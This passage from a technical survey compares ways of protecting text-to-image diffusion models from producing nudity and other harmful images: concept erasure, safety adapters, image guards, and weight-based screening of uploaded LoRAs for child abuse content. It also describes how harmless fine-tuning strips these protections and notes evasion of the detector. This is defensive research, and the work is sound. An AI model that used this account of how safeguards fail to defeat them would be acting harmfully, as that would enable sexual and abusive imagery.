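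The proposed cause is that these methods draw starting noise at random during training. After the first updates, only some starting noises still lead to nudity, so most of the remaining updates go to cases that are already safe. Simply training for longer could damage ordinary pictures.

The remedy is to concentrate on the noises that still fail. At each step, the model generates pictures from 20 starting noises, and a classifier gives each picture a score a between 0 and 1 for nudity. The training loss for a picture then gets the weight

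w = a / (ā + 0.0001)

where ā is the average score. With four pictures scored 0.9, 0.6, 0.1 and 0, the average is 0.4 and the weights are about 2.25, 1.5, 0.25 and 0. Only the four highest-weighted pictures out of the 20 are used for the update.

The new sampling reduced the number of unsafe images by 44% to 88% across four erasure methods, measured with a different classifier from the one used in training. ACE improved most, with nudity after a pass falling from 4% to 0.5%, but its training time on one A100 card rose from 4 hours 40 minutes to 7 hours 20 minutes. The problem also affects FLUX.1-dev, a newer model, though the new sampling helped less there. Over 20 seeds, the model's unsafe-image rate was 39% without protection, 25% with the erasure method EraseAnything, and 18% with the new sampling added.

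Even a test with 20 seeds can miss rare failures. If 1% of starting noises led to nudity for some prompt, the test would produce no nudity 82% of the time.

### Harmless training that undoes the protection

People often fine-tune an image model, training it further on their own pictures, to teach it a style or a subject. *Safety Alignment Backfires* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2024) showed that fine-tuning can remove the protection even when the new pictures are harmless.

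They started with Stable Diffusion 1.4 and two safety adapters against nudity, one trained with ESD's method and the other with SDD's, which teaches the model to treat a forbidden prompt like an empty one. They then trained a second LoRA on cartoon images from Pokémon, Naruto or Danbooru, an anime image site. They had checked the images by hand for exposed body parts, and the captions contained no harmful words, though some of the Danbooru images were suggestive.

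The table shows the percentage of generated images in which NudeNet detected exposed body parts. "Attached" means the safety adapter was active while the new adapter was training.

| Safety adapter | Before | Pokémon | Naruto | Danbooru | Average after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.5 | 47.0 | 53.0 | 52.5 | 50.8 |
| ESD, attached | 4.5 | 12.0 | 14.0 | 25.3 | 17.1 |
| ESD, detached | 4.5 | 2.5 | 7.3 | 8.5 | 6.1 |
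| SDD, attached | 3.7 | 21.3 | 27.5 | 38.5 | 29.1 |
| SDD, detached | 3.7 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.3 | 1.8 |

With the ESD adapter attached, the rate rose from 4.5% to 17.1% on average. Training on cartoons can't by itself explain this, because the same training made the unprotected model slightly less likely to draw exposed bodies. In some cases the rate with the adapter rose much more, such as from 8% to 50% on one set of openly sexual prompts after training on Danbooru.

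Kim and colleagues call their remedy Modular LoRA. They detach the safety adapter, train the new adapter on the original model, and then use both together. This kept the average at 6.1% for ESD and brought it below its starting point for SDD.

Their explanation is that when a model is fine-tuned with the safety adapter attached, training first cancels the adapter's effect. Suppose one weight is 1.0 in the original model, the safety adapter subtracts 0.4, and the cartoon style works best at 1.1. With the safety adapter attached, training starts from 0.6, so the new adapter learns to add 0.5, of which 0.4 only restores what the safety adapter removed. With the safety adapter detached, training starts from 1.0 and the new adapter learns to add 0.1. Reattaching the safety adapter then brings the weight to 0.7, close to its protected value of 0.6.

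When Kim and colleagues generated images after every 200 training steps, nudity returned before the cartoon style appeared, which fits this account. Training on as few as five pictures also weakened the protection early on.

They then subtracted each adapter from the original model to see what it had learned. Subtracting the safety adapter made the model draw explicit images for a mildly suggestive prompt, as expected if the adapter suppresses nudity. Subtracting the Pokémon adapter partly suppressed nudity even when the prompt asked for it. In the example, subtracting the attached adapter's 0.5 from the original 1.0 gives 0.5, close to the protected 0.6. So the Pokémon adapter seems to have learned roughly the reverse of what the safety adapter learned, although its training pictures contained no nudity.

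The evidence from subtraction consists of sample pictures, but another experiment measured how often the model produced harmful images. Kim and colleagues trained adapters on five photographs of sneakers and added them to the original, unprotected model. With the adapter trained while the safety adapter was attached, 62% of the images were harmful, compared with 32% for the one trained with it detached.

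The size of the effect depends on how the developer adds the protection. When ESD changed the model's full weights instead of training a LoRA, later fine-tuning with a LoRA barely changed the share of images classified as unsafe (9.2% before and 8.9% after). There is also less evidence for harms other than nudity. The ESD adapter gave much weaker protection on a set of prompts for harmful content in general, where Q16 still flagged 41.4% of images. That share rose to 66.6% after attached training but only to 48.7% after detached training, so detachment preserved most of the protection.

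Modular LoRA suits a company that fine-tunes models for its customers, because the company controls the training and can reattach the safety adapter before anyone uses the fine-tuned model. Someone who fine-tunes a downloaded model has to choose to follow this procedure and needs the unprotected weights to do so.

Later work has sought protection that survives ordinary fine-tuning. *Projected Gradient Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) starts from a model that has already had a concept erased. It uses prompts for visually similar concepts to identify the weight changes most likely to bring back the erased concept's visual features, and blocks those changes during later fine-tuning. Nothing has to be detached, but whoever fine-tunes the model still has to use the method. *Erased but Recoverable* (November 2026) points out that fine-tuning can reshape a model's representation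 of an erased concept whether it updates a few modules or much of the model.

### What survives when the weights are public

Filters, steering and separate adapters are easy to leave out of a published model. An adapter merged into the weights is hard to remove without the adapter file or the original weights. But merging doesn't protect against fine-tuning, because a merged adapter gives the model the same weights as an attached one. The cartoon training could cancel it in the same way.

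A developer can still make the merged change more thorough. Zheng and colleagues designed OPSD-Erase, published in November 2026, to do this. They argue that most erasure methods train on the wrong latents, the half-formed pictures inside the generator. Some methods use latents from pictures that the original model generated. Once the protected model begins to generate something else, it reaches latents it was never trained on and may drift back towards the forbidden content.

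OPSD-Erase trains the model on the latents that it reaches itself:

1. The model being trained generates a picture from a harmful prompt, p_U, and saves the latent x at every step.
2. At each saved latent, a frozen copy of the original model computes the next latent for a safe prompt, p_S.
3. Training moves the new model's next latent for the harmful prompt towards that safe one.

If μ is the latent after one more step, the loss at each saved latent is

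½ · ‖μ_θ(x, p_U) − μ*(x, p_S)‖²

where μ_θ comes from the model in training and μ* from the frozen copy. The target is much like that of noise matching, but x now comes from the model's current behaviour. The method also trains on harmless prompts, for which the model has to match the frozen copy on the same prompt. The trained part is a LoRA in the attention layers, so a developer has to merge it before release.

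Zheng and colleagues tested the diagnosis on Stable Diffusion 1.4 by measuring the gap between each protected model's next latent and the safe one. With Kumari and colleagues' method, which trains on a fixed set of pictures, the gap grew as the protected model moved away from the original model's path. The gap remained substantial throughout for UCE and SPM. It stayed small for OPSD-Erase, as expected, because OPSD-Erase is trained to minimise it.

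The safety results are better evidence. Across all seven I2P categories combined, the share of unsafe images fell from 35.6% to 4.0% on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and from 12.2% to 4.1% on Z-Image. On self-harm prompts, it fell from 35.5% to 3.8% on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and from 13.5% to 5.2% on Z-Image. A version trained only against nudity on Stable Diffusion 1.4 kept the share at or below 2% on each of the four hostile prompt sets.

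On Z-Image, the GenEval score fell from 61.2 to 55.2 for the version covering all seven categories, but by only about two points for the nudity version. Zheng and colleagues describe ordinary image quality as close to the original, which is generous for the seven-category version.

A developer can also extend the protection over time. After ten rounds of training on Z-Image, each erasing one more everyday object, all ten objects were still erased, and the GenEval score was 61.6. Harm categories may be harder to add one by one, because they overlap more than objects like bananas and umbrellas do.

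OPSD-Erase takes more computation than methods that train on a fixed set of pictures, because the model has to keep generating new ones. Zheng and colleagues tested only text prompts, so the forbidden content might return when a user supplies a picture to edit. They also exclude later fine-tuning from their claims, because someone who can retrain the model can in principle teach it the content again.

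### Screening uploaded adapters

Sites that host models can't prevent this retraining, but they can check uploaded adapters. These checks rely mainly on the uploader's description, tags and sample pictures, which may be incomplete or false. *Discovering Undisclosed Concepts in LoRA Adapters for Diffusion-Based AIGC Models* (Qiu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of 221,304 models and adapters on Civitai, about 15% of which were flagged as targeting real people.

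A site could load a suspicious adapter and generate test images. For sexual images of children, however, doing so may itself be a crime. Africa, Heine and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights*, developed a check at the UK AI Security Institute that never runs the model. (CSAM stands for child sexual abuse material.)

The check uses the fact that a LoRA's update, BA, has a strongest direction. In the simplest case, the update to an input x is

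B A x = γ · (a · x) · w

Here, a determines which inputs trigger the adapter, w is what it adds to the layer's output, and γ is its strength. The check extracts the direction of w and ignores its length. For a rank-1 adapter with B = (−0.6, 0.3), this direction is (−0.89, 0.45), and doubling the adapter's strength wouldn't change it. For higher ranks, the check uses singular value decomposition, a standard matrix calculation, to find the strongest output direction. Africa and colleagues join the directions from 16 layers of Stable Diffusion 1.5 into one list of 12,480 numbers and give it to a simple classifier.

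The researchers couldn't lawfully train the classifier on the adapters it is meant to find. Instead, they trained 300 harmless adapters on synthetic faces of children, youths or adults, and used age as a stand-in. The classifier scored 0.993 at telling the three groups apart, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The method worked similarly on SDXL and FLUX.1-schnell, although each base model needs its own classifier.

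False alarms matter because most uploads have nothing to do with children. The classifier made no confident age prediction for any of 627 adapters trained on subjects such as birds, scenes and textures, but the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 0.6%. At that rate, it would raise almost 400 false alarms across the 63,288 adapters that Africa and colleagues collected from one hosting site.

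Disguising an adapter doesn't necessarily defeat the check. Adding noise to the weights or storing them less precisely barely lowered the score. Even when a secret trigger word was needed to bring out what an adapter had learned, the classifier scored 0.96 for children. Africa and colleagues also found two evasion techniques that worked moderately well, and withheld the details.

The main limitation is that many adapters that depict children's faces are harmless, so a site can use a positive result only to decide which uploads to investigate first. A second classifier, trained on lawful adult content, might help narrow the list, but nobody has tested whether the two together would identify abusive adapters. The method also hasn't been tested on adapters that change only the text encoder.

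For other kinds of content, a site can look for a concept that nobody has named. Qiu and colleagues use the other half of the update, the input directions that trigger the adapter. Their method first searches, without using any images, for prompts that match those directions. It then generates pictures from a shortlist of these prompts, with and without the adapter, and keeps the prompt whose pictures with the adapter are consistent with one another and clearly different from the base model's. This could expose an undisclosed celebrity or cartoon character, but it is unsuitable for suspected child abuse content because it generates images.

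## Counting the upkeep and choosing a combination

A safety system needs work long after it has passed its tests, whenever the operator rewrites the policy, replaces the base model, or finds that people are asking for content nobody had listed. The table shows what the operator must redo after each kind of change.

| Part | New harm category | Changed rule in one category | New base model |
|---|---|---|---|
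| Category definitions | Write one | Rewrite one | Keep |
| Test sets | Add prompts and labels | Relabel borderline cases | Keep the prompts, generate new images |
| Training pairs | Write prompts, generate images | Replace the affected pairs | Keep the prompts, generate new images |
| Category adapters | Train one | Retrain one | Retrain all, except on close relatives |
| Merged adapter | Merge again | Merge again | Merge again |
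| Gates | Add one and check the others | Recalibrate one | Recalibrate all |
| Prompt and image filters | Edit the list or policy, or retrain | Edit the list or policy, or retrain | Usually keep |
| Thresholds | Set one | Check one | Check all |

Suppose an operator has counted healed scars as self-harm and now wants to allow them. With a guard that follows a written policy, the operator changes one sentence and tests the result. With an adapter, the developer has to move the scar pictures from the unsafe pairs to the harmless examples, retrain the self-harm adapter for every base model, merge again and repeat the tests.

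### Training hours and testing hours

Liu and colleagues' timings for AlignGuard give an idea of the training cost. An operator that runs Stable Diffusion 1.5, Stable Diffusion 2.1 and SDXL, with seven category adapters for each, needs

7 × 2 + 7 × 2 + 7 × 18 = 154 GPU-hours

This is less than a week on one card, and SDXL takes 126 of those hours. Changing a rule in one category takes 22 hours, because the operator has to retrain one adapter for each model.

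Generating the training pairs can take longer than training the adapters. AlignGuard uses 15,690 pairs, and the model that needs protection generates both pictures in each pair. At three seconds per picture, roughly what Lyu and colleagues measured for Stable Diffusion on an A100 card, generating the pairs takes 26 hours for one model, compared with 14 hours for training its seven adapters. If a person spent ten seconds checking each pair, that would add 44 hours.

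Testing takes the longest if the operator can switch the adapters on and off separately. Seven adapters have 21 pairs and 2⁷ − 1 = 127 non-empty combinations. Suppose a test uses 1,000 harmful prompts for each of the seven categories and 4,000 harmless ones, with one picture per prompt. At three seconds per picture, one test takes about 9.2 hours.

| What the operator tests on one Stable Diffusion model | Tests | GPU-hours |
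|---|---|---|
| One merged adapter | 1 | 9 |
| Each adapter, each pair and all seven together | 29 | 266 |
| Every combination | 127 | 1,164 |

Testing every combination on one model would take more than seven times as long as training all the adapters for all three models. An eighth category would double the number of combinations. Testing only the pairs is a reasonable compromise, but it misses interference that appears only with three or more adapters. The operator can avoid most of this work by offering a few fixed settings, such as "standard" and "adult", instead of seven switches. This doesn't help if a gate chooses the adapters for each prompt, because any combination can then occur.

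Retraining may also produce a weaker adapter than the original. In *Personalized Safety Alignment for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Lei, Bai and colleagues (2025) retrained AlignGuard, which they call by its earlier name, SafetyDPO, on their own dataset. On CoProV2 prompts, the retrained adapter cut Stable Diffusion 1.5's unsafe-image rate from 43% to 36%, whereas Liu and colleagues' original had cut it from 51% to 7%. The training pictures may explain part of the difference, because Lei and colleagues generated theirs with FLUX.1-dev instead of the model they were protecting. A developer that saves time by reusing one model's pictures to train an adapter for another should check that the adapter still works.

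### Editing a policy instead of retraining

A guard with an editable policy avoids most of this work, but it has to run on every image, while a merged adapter adds no time per image. PolicyShiftGuard-7B, the most accurate guard in Song and colleagues' test of changing policies, took 164 milliseconds per image. For a service that makes a million images a day, the guard would need about 46 GPU-hours a day, and its total would pass the 154 hours of adapter training on the fourth day. At 10,000 images a day, reaching that point would take 11 months.

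Compute is only part of the comparison. One guard can serve every base model, and editing its policy takes minutes of staff time instead of days.

"Editable" also means different things for different guards. Piao and colleagues compared the options:

- LlavaGuard lets the operator exempt a category or adjust the rules within its nine categories, but not add a category.
- Llama Guard lets the operator exempt a category, but larger changes require retraining.
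- ShieldGemma accepts edited instructions and new thresholds.
- OpenAI's moderation service doesn't let users change the policy.

A guard's score under its original policy poorly predicts how well it will apply an edited one. QwenGuard-7B scored 84.6 on the LlavaGuard benchmark but 32.8 on Piao and colleagues' test with five policies. It had also become worse at following instructions in general, scoring 12.1 on BLINK, a set of visual questions unrelated to safety, compared with 54.7 for the general Qwen model. When Piao and colleagues trained a model on the same data by reinforcement learning, it scored 71.8 on the LlavaGuard benchmark and kept almost all of its general ability, but its score of 45.6 on the five policies was below the general model's 48.7. An operator that expects to rewrite its policy often should therefore include a general model in its trials.

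### Moving an adapter to another base model

Retraining would matter less if an adapter could move from one model to another. Lyu and colleagues say that SPM, their rank-1 adapter, transfers to most other diffusion models without retraining. They trained adapters on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and used them on version 1.5 and the popular community models Chilloutmix, Realistic Vision and Dreamshaper. In the sample pictures, the unwanted content disappeared and other content stayed much the same.

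The evidence supports a narrower claim, because all of these models are closely related and have the same layer sizes, and sample pictures don't give an unsafe-image rate. Lyu and colleagues ran separate erasure experiments for Stable Diffusion 2.1 and SDXL. An adapter can't move directly from version 1.4 to 2.1, because the text encoder in 1.4 produces vectors of 768 numbers and the one in 2.1 produces vectors of 1,024.

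Lyu and colleagues also calculated how much time transfer saves. SPM takes 1.2 hours of training per concept, however many compatible models use the adapter. ESD takes 0.7 hours per concept for each model. For 20 concepts and five models, that is 24 hours for SPM and 70 for ESD. But their calculation includes only 300 pictures. With 20 adapters attached, SPM takes six seconds per picture instead of three. After about 55,000 pictures, the extra generation time cancels out the 46 hours saved in training.

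An adapter may not fit even a smaller version of the model it was trained on. *Zero-Shot Adaptation of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning in Diffusion Models* (2025) points out that an SDXL LoRA doesn't fit SSD-1B, a compressed version of SDXL. Its method, ProLoRA, compares the layers of the two models and converts the LoRA's effect on the old weights into an equivalent change to the new ones, without the original training data. *LoRA-X* (2025) uses a similar method that finds corresponding layers in the two models. The transferred adapters scored about the same as those trained directly on the new model.

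LoRA-X's tests used adapters for visual styles, though. A style is still recognisable if it weakens slightly in transfer, but the same weakening in a safety adapter may let through many more harmful pictures. An operator could use a converted adapter as a starting point but should measure its unsafe-image rate again.

Moving to a current architecture is harder. Han and Li say that their safety adapter for Stable Diffusion can't be applied directly to FLUX, where text and image tokens attend to each other in both directions.

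The text encoder is easier to reuse, because different image models often share one. *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection* (2026) edits only the CLIP encoder. Putting the edited encoder into FLUX.1-dev, with no further training, nearly halved the amount of nudity and left the CLIP score on COCO captions unchanged. Diff-Q, which also edits the encoder, had little effect on FLUX. These limited results may be partly because FLUX.1-dev has a second text encoder, T5, which supplies the detailed sequence of words.

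Farashah and colleagues put both encoders, which they had trained for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, into FLUX.1-dev unchanged. Their method had the lowest attack success rate of those compared on all three sets of nudity prompts. But the rates were well above those on Stable Diffusion, and NudeNet still flagged 48.1% of images from the Ring-A-Bell prompts, including some of clothed people. An encoder trained for another model is therefore useful as a stopgap while the developer trains an adapter for the new one.

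Steering directions may transfer more widely. *Do Models Share Safety Representations?* (2026) takes a safety direction from a language model and fits it to an image model using only safe data. This reduced unsafe output on I2P for FLUX.1-schnell, FLUX.1-dev, Qwen-Image and Z-Image-Turbo. The operator still has to choose a steering strength for each model. The main tests used 3 for Z-Image-Turbo and 5 for the others. Stronger steering can make images match their prompts less closely.

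### Requests that arrive one after another

Most erasure studies start with a complete list of what to remove. In practice, complaints arrive over time, perhaps from an artist in March and a celebrity in June. Training the already edited model a little further after each complaint can ruin it.

In *Continual Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Lee, Mai and colleagues (2025) used Kumari and colleagues' erasure method to remove 12 styles or 12 objects, one at a time, from a version of Stable Diffusion. The removed concepts did not return, but the model began to lose other content after only a few removals, and after 12 it no longer produced meaningful pictures.

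Starting again from the original weights and removing the whole list each time preserved far more, but it takes longer to train. If training time is proportional to the number of concepts, 12 successive requests require 1 + 2 + … + 12 = 78 units of training instead of 12.

Lee and colleagues attribute the collapse to drift, the distance d between the current weights and the original ones. To a good approximation, the change in the model's error on content it should keep is at most

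‖g‖ · d + ½ · ‖H‖ · d²

where g and H are the slope and curvature of that error at the original weights. Doubling the drift can therefore quadruple the second term. This is an upper limit, so it permits the damage without proving that drift caused it. Their experiments add some support, because drift grew sharply with successive training and stayed nearly constant when they removed the whole list at once. The number of training steps wasn't the explanation. After six concepts, both approaches had used about 2,100 steps, and successive training had still drifted much further.

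Lee and colleagues removed each concept separately from the original model and then merged the results. This preserved other content better than the other general remedies they tried. It suits category adapters particularly well because an operator with separate adapters can train each new one on the original base model and merge the whole set again.

However, when Lee and colleagues moved gradually from the original weights to the edited ones, pictures of many concepts hardly changed until a certain point, where the concept suddenly disappeared. An adapter reduced to half strength by a merge or gate may therefore provide much less than half of its protection.

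Similar concepts need extra care. For these, Lee and colleagues use a language model to list related concepts that the model should keep, and remove from each training update the part that would change them:

g′ = (I − P) g

Now g is the update for the unwanted concept, and P projects onto the space spanned by the related concepts' text embeddings. This method preserved related concepts best, and Lee and colleagues recommend combining it with training only the weights that matter most to the erasure.

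Twelve requests are few for a large service. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference*, made 100 successive edits to Stable Diffusion 1.4. Their method, CEASE, calculates each edit directly, without training. An edit to a weight matrix has the form

W_new = W + α βᵀ

where β determines which text triggers the edit and α is what it adds. A prompt for a bowl of fruit may trigger each celebrity edit very slightly. If 100 edits each add 0.01 in the same direction, the total change is 1. If their directions are all perpendicular, it is only 0.1.

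CEASE reduces this build-up in two ways. Every celebrity edit replaces the celebrity with "person", so the method first requires each edit to leave the embedding of "person" unchanged. When a new edit would interfere with earlier ones, the method also removes the part of α that lies along the main directions of those earlier edits. Both steps lowered FID, which here measures the distance from the unedited model's pictures. Adding the first step to SPEED, the method that CEASE extends, cut FID on COCO captions from 107 to 49, and adding the second cut it to 46.

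The table shows the results after 100 celebrity edits. A vision-language model tried to name the person in each picture.

| Method | Erased celebrities recognised | Other celebrities recognised | CLIP score on COCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edits | 88.0% | 70.6% | 26.5 |
| ESD | 23.0% | 12.9% | 22.0 |
| UCE | 0.0% | 0.0% | 13.2 |
| Lee and colleagues' projection | 0.0% | 0.0% | 14.2 |
| Sculpting Memory | 1.0% | 0.3% | 25.3 |
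| SPEED | 0.3% | 54.4% | 22.1 |
| CEASE | 3.5% | 65.9% | 26.2 |

Several methods achieved perfect erasure by destroying the model's ability to draw any celebrity. CEASE erased slightly less and preserved nearly everything else. However, Wu and colleagues overstate one result when they say that, for artistic styles, CEASE reduced FID on COCO by 73% relative to the strongest earlier method. The 73% is relative to SPEED. Sculpting Memory had a lower FID than CEASE (42.5 against 50.3), although it preserved other styles less well.

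None of these sequences included a harm category. Violence, self-harm and sexual content lack the obvious shared replacement that celebrities have. Wu and colleagues also leave FLUX for future work. *Compensation-free Machine Unlearning in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models by Eliminating the Mutual Information* (2026) reports that none of six successively erased styles came back, but that sequence didn't include a harm category either. The best evidence on a newer architecture comes from Zheng and colleagues, who erased everyday objects from Z-Image over ten rounds.

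### Different limits for different users

A children's app and a tool for horror illustrators need different limits, and so may two users of the same service. Lei and colleagues trained one adapter that adjusts to the user. They invented 1,000 user profiles, each with an age, gender, religion and state of mental and physical health. They used a language model to select which of seven harm categories each user should avoid and to turn each profile into a vector, u.

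The adapter adds a second attention branch to the image network. The original branch attends to the prompt and the new one to the user's vector, and the layer adds the two outputs:

Z′ = A_text + A_user

Training uses preference pairs, as AlignGuard does, but the preferred picture depends on the user. For a harmful prompt, the safe picture is preferred if the user wants to avoid that category of content, and the harmful picture is preferred if the user tolerates it.

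Lei and colleagues tested the adapter with five representative profiles, from the most permissive (level 1) to the strictest (level 5). These are the results on SDXL. Sage is their own dataset of 44,100 pairs of prompts and pictures.

| Version | Unsafe on Sage | Unsafe on I2P | FID on COCO | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 58% | 31% | 22.0 | 36.0 |
| AlignGuard, retrained | 45% | 25% | 28.8 | 34.2 |
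| Level 1 | 39% | 18% | 22.3 | 36.4 |
| Level 3 | 29% | 12% | 25.2 | 35.9 |
| Level 5 | 10% | 5% | 34.1 | 34.3 |

The levels let an operator choose between safety and image quality. The evidence that the adapter suits individual users is much weaker. GPT-4.1-mini judged whether each picture stayed within a user's limits. For profiles that weren't in the training data, 64.3% of the adapter's SDXL pictures passed, compared with 60.3% of AlignGuard's. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, the figures were 57.7% and 56.4%.

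No real users took part, and the rules behind the profiles are crude. The language model's instructions tell it to consider forbidding hateful content and propaganda when a user is Muslim, Christian or Buddhist, even though other people may not want to see them either. A real service would also have to collect sensitive information about health and religion, and users could lie about their age.

A service can get most of the benefit without any of this by offering two or three safety levels on a settings page and testing each one as a separate product. It should also apply some limits to everyone, because the training rewards harmful pictures in any category that a profile permits.

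Training the adapter took 48 GPU-hours for Stable Diffusion 1.5 (6 hours on eight graphics cards) and 336 GPU-hours for SDXL (42 hours on eight cards). That is more than AlignGuard's seven adapters need, but the operator maintains only one adapter for each base model.

### A failure in a deployed service, and a legal duty

In January 2026, users of the social network X were asking its chatbot, Grok, to edit photographs of real women, and in some cases children, to show them in bikinis or underwear. X first limited image generation in public replies to paying subscribers, and later said it would block such edits of real people.

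Many of the safety components tested in research would have missed these pictures. Most policies allow bikinis, and a nudity detector set to look for exposed genitals wouldn't flag them. The harm came from undressing a real person without consent, which a filter can recognise only if it compares the request, the uploaded photograph and the result. An adapter trained only on written prompts may not cover edits to photographs. An operator that accepts uploads therefore needs a separate category for sexualised edits of real people, with its own tests.

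In the United States, the Take It Down Act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of a person without their consent, including realistic images made with AI. Since May 2026 it has also required platforms that host users' content to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request, and to make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies. No adapter or filter can meet this duty, because the images have already been published. Platforms need a reporting form, staff to review requests and a way to find copies.

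### Choosing a combination

A hosted service should usually start with a prompt filter and an image guard, as OpenAI does in ChatGPT. Both keep working when the base model changes, and the operator can update them quickly. Steering can handle a new problem for a few days while staff write a proper rule.

An adapter is worth adding if the filters block many requests that a milder picture would satisfy, or if one base model will stay in use for a long time. One merged adapter is a sensible default. Separate adapters require more testing, so they make sense only if the service needs to offer different rules to different customers.

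**A publisher of weights** can rely only on protection merged into the weights, so it should keep the original weights and the adapter file private and test whether the protection still works after ordinary fine-tuning. The publisher can't recall a model that people have downloaded, so a changed rule takes effect only in the next version. It should therefore concentrate on harms whose definition is unlikely to change. For each new version, it should train the protection from the private original weights instead of editing the last release again.

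**A provider of fine-tuning** can use Modular LoRA, which detaches the safety adapter during the customer's training and reattaches it afterwards. The customers' models are all closely related to one base model, and SPM's transfer results are most encouraging for such models. An image guard should still check the output, because the model may learn something from a customer's images that the adapter doesn't cover.

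The provider can't run a nine-hour test for every customer, but a test with 500 prompts takes only about 25 minutes at three seconds per picture. The provider can reserve the full test for models that do badly on the short one or attract many users.
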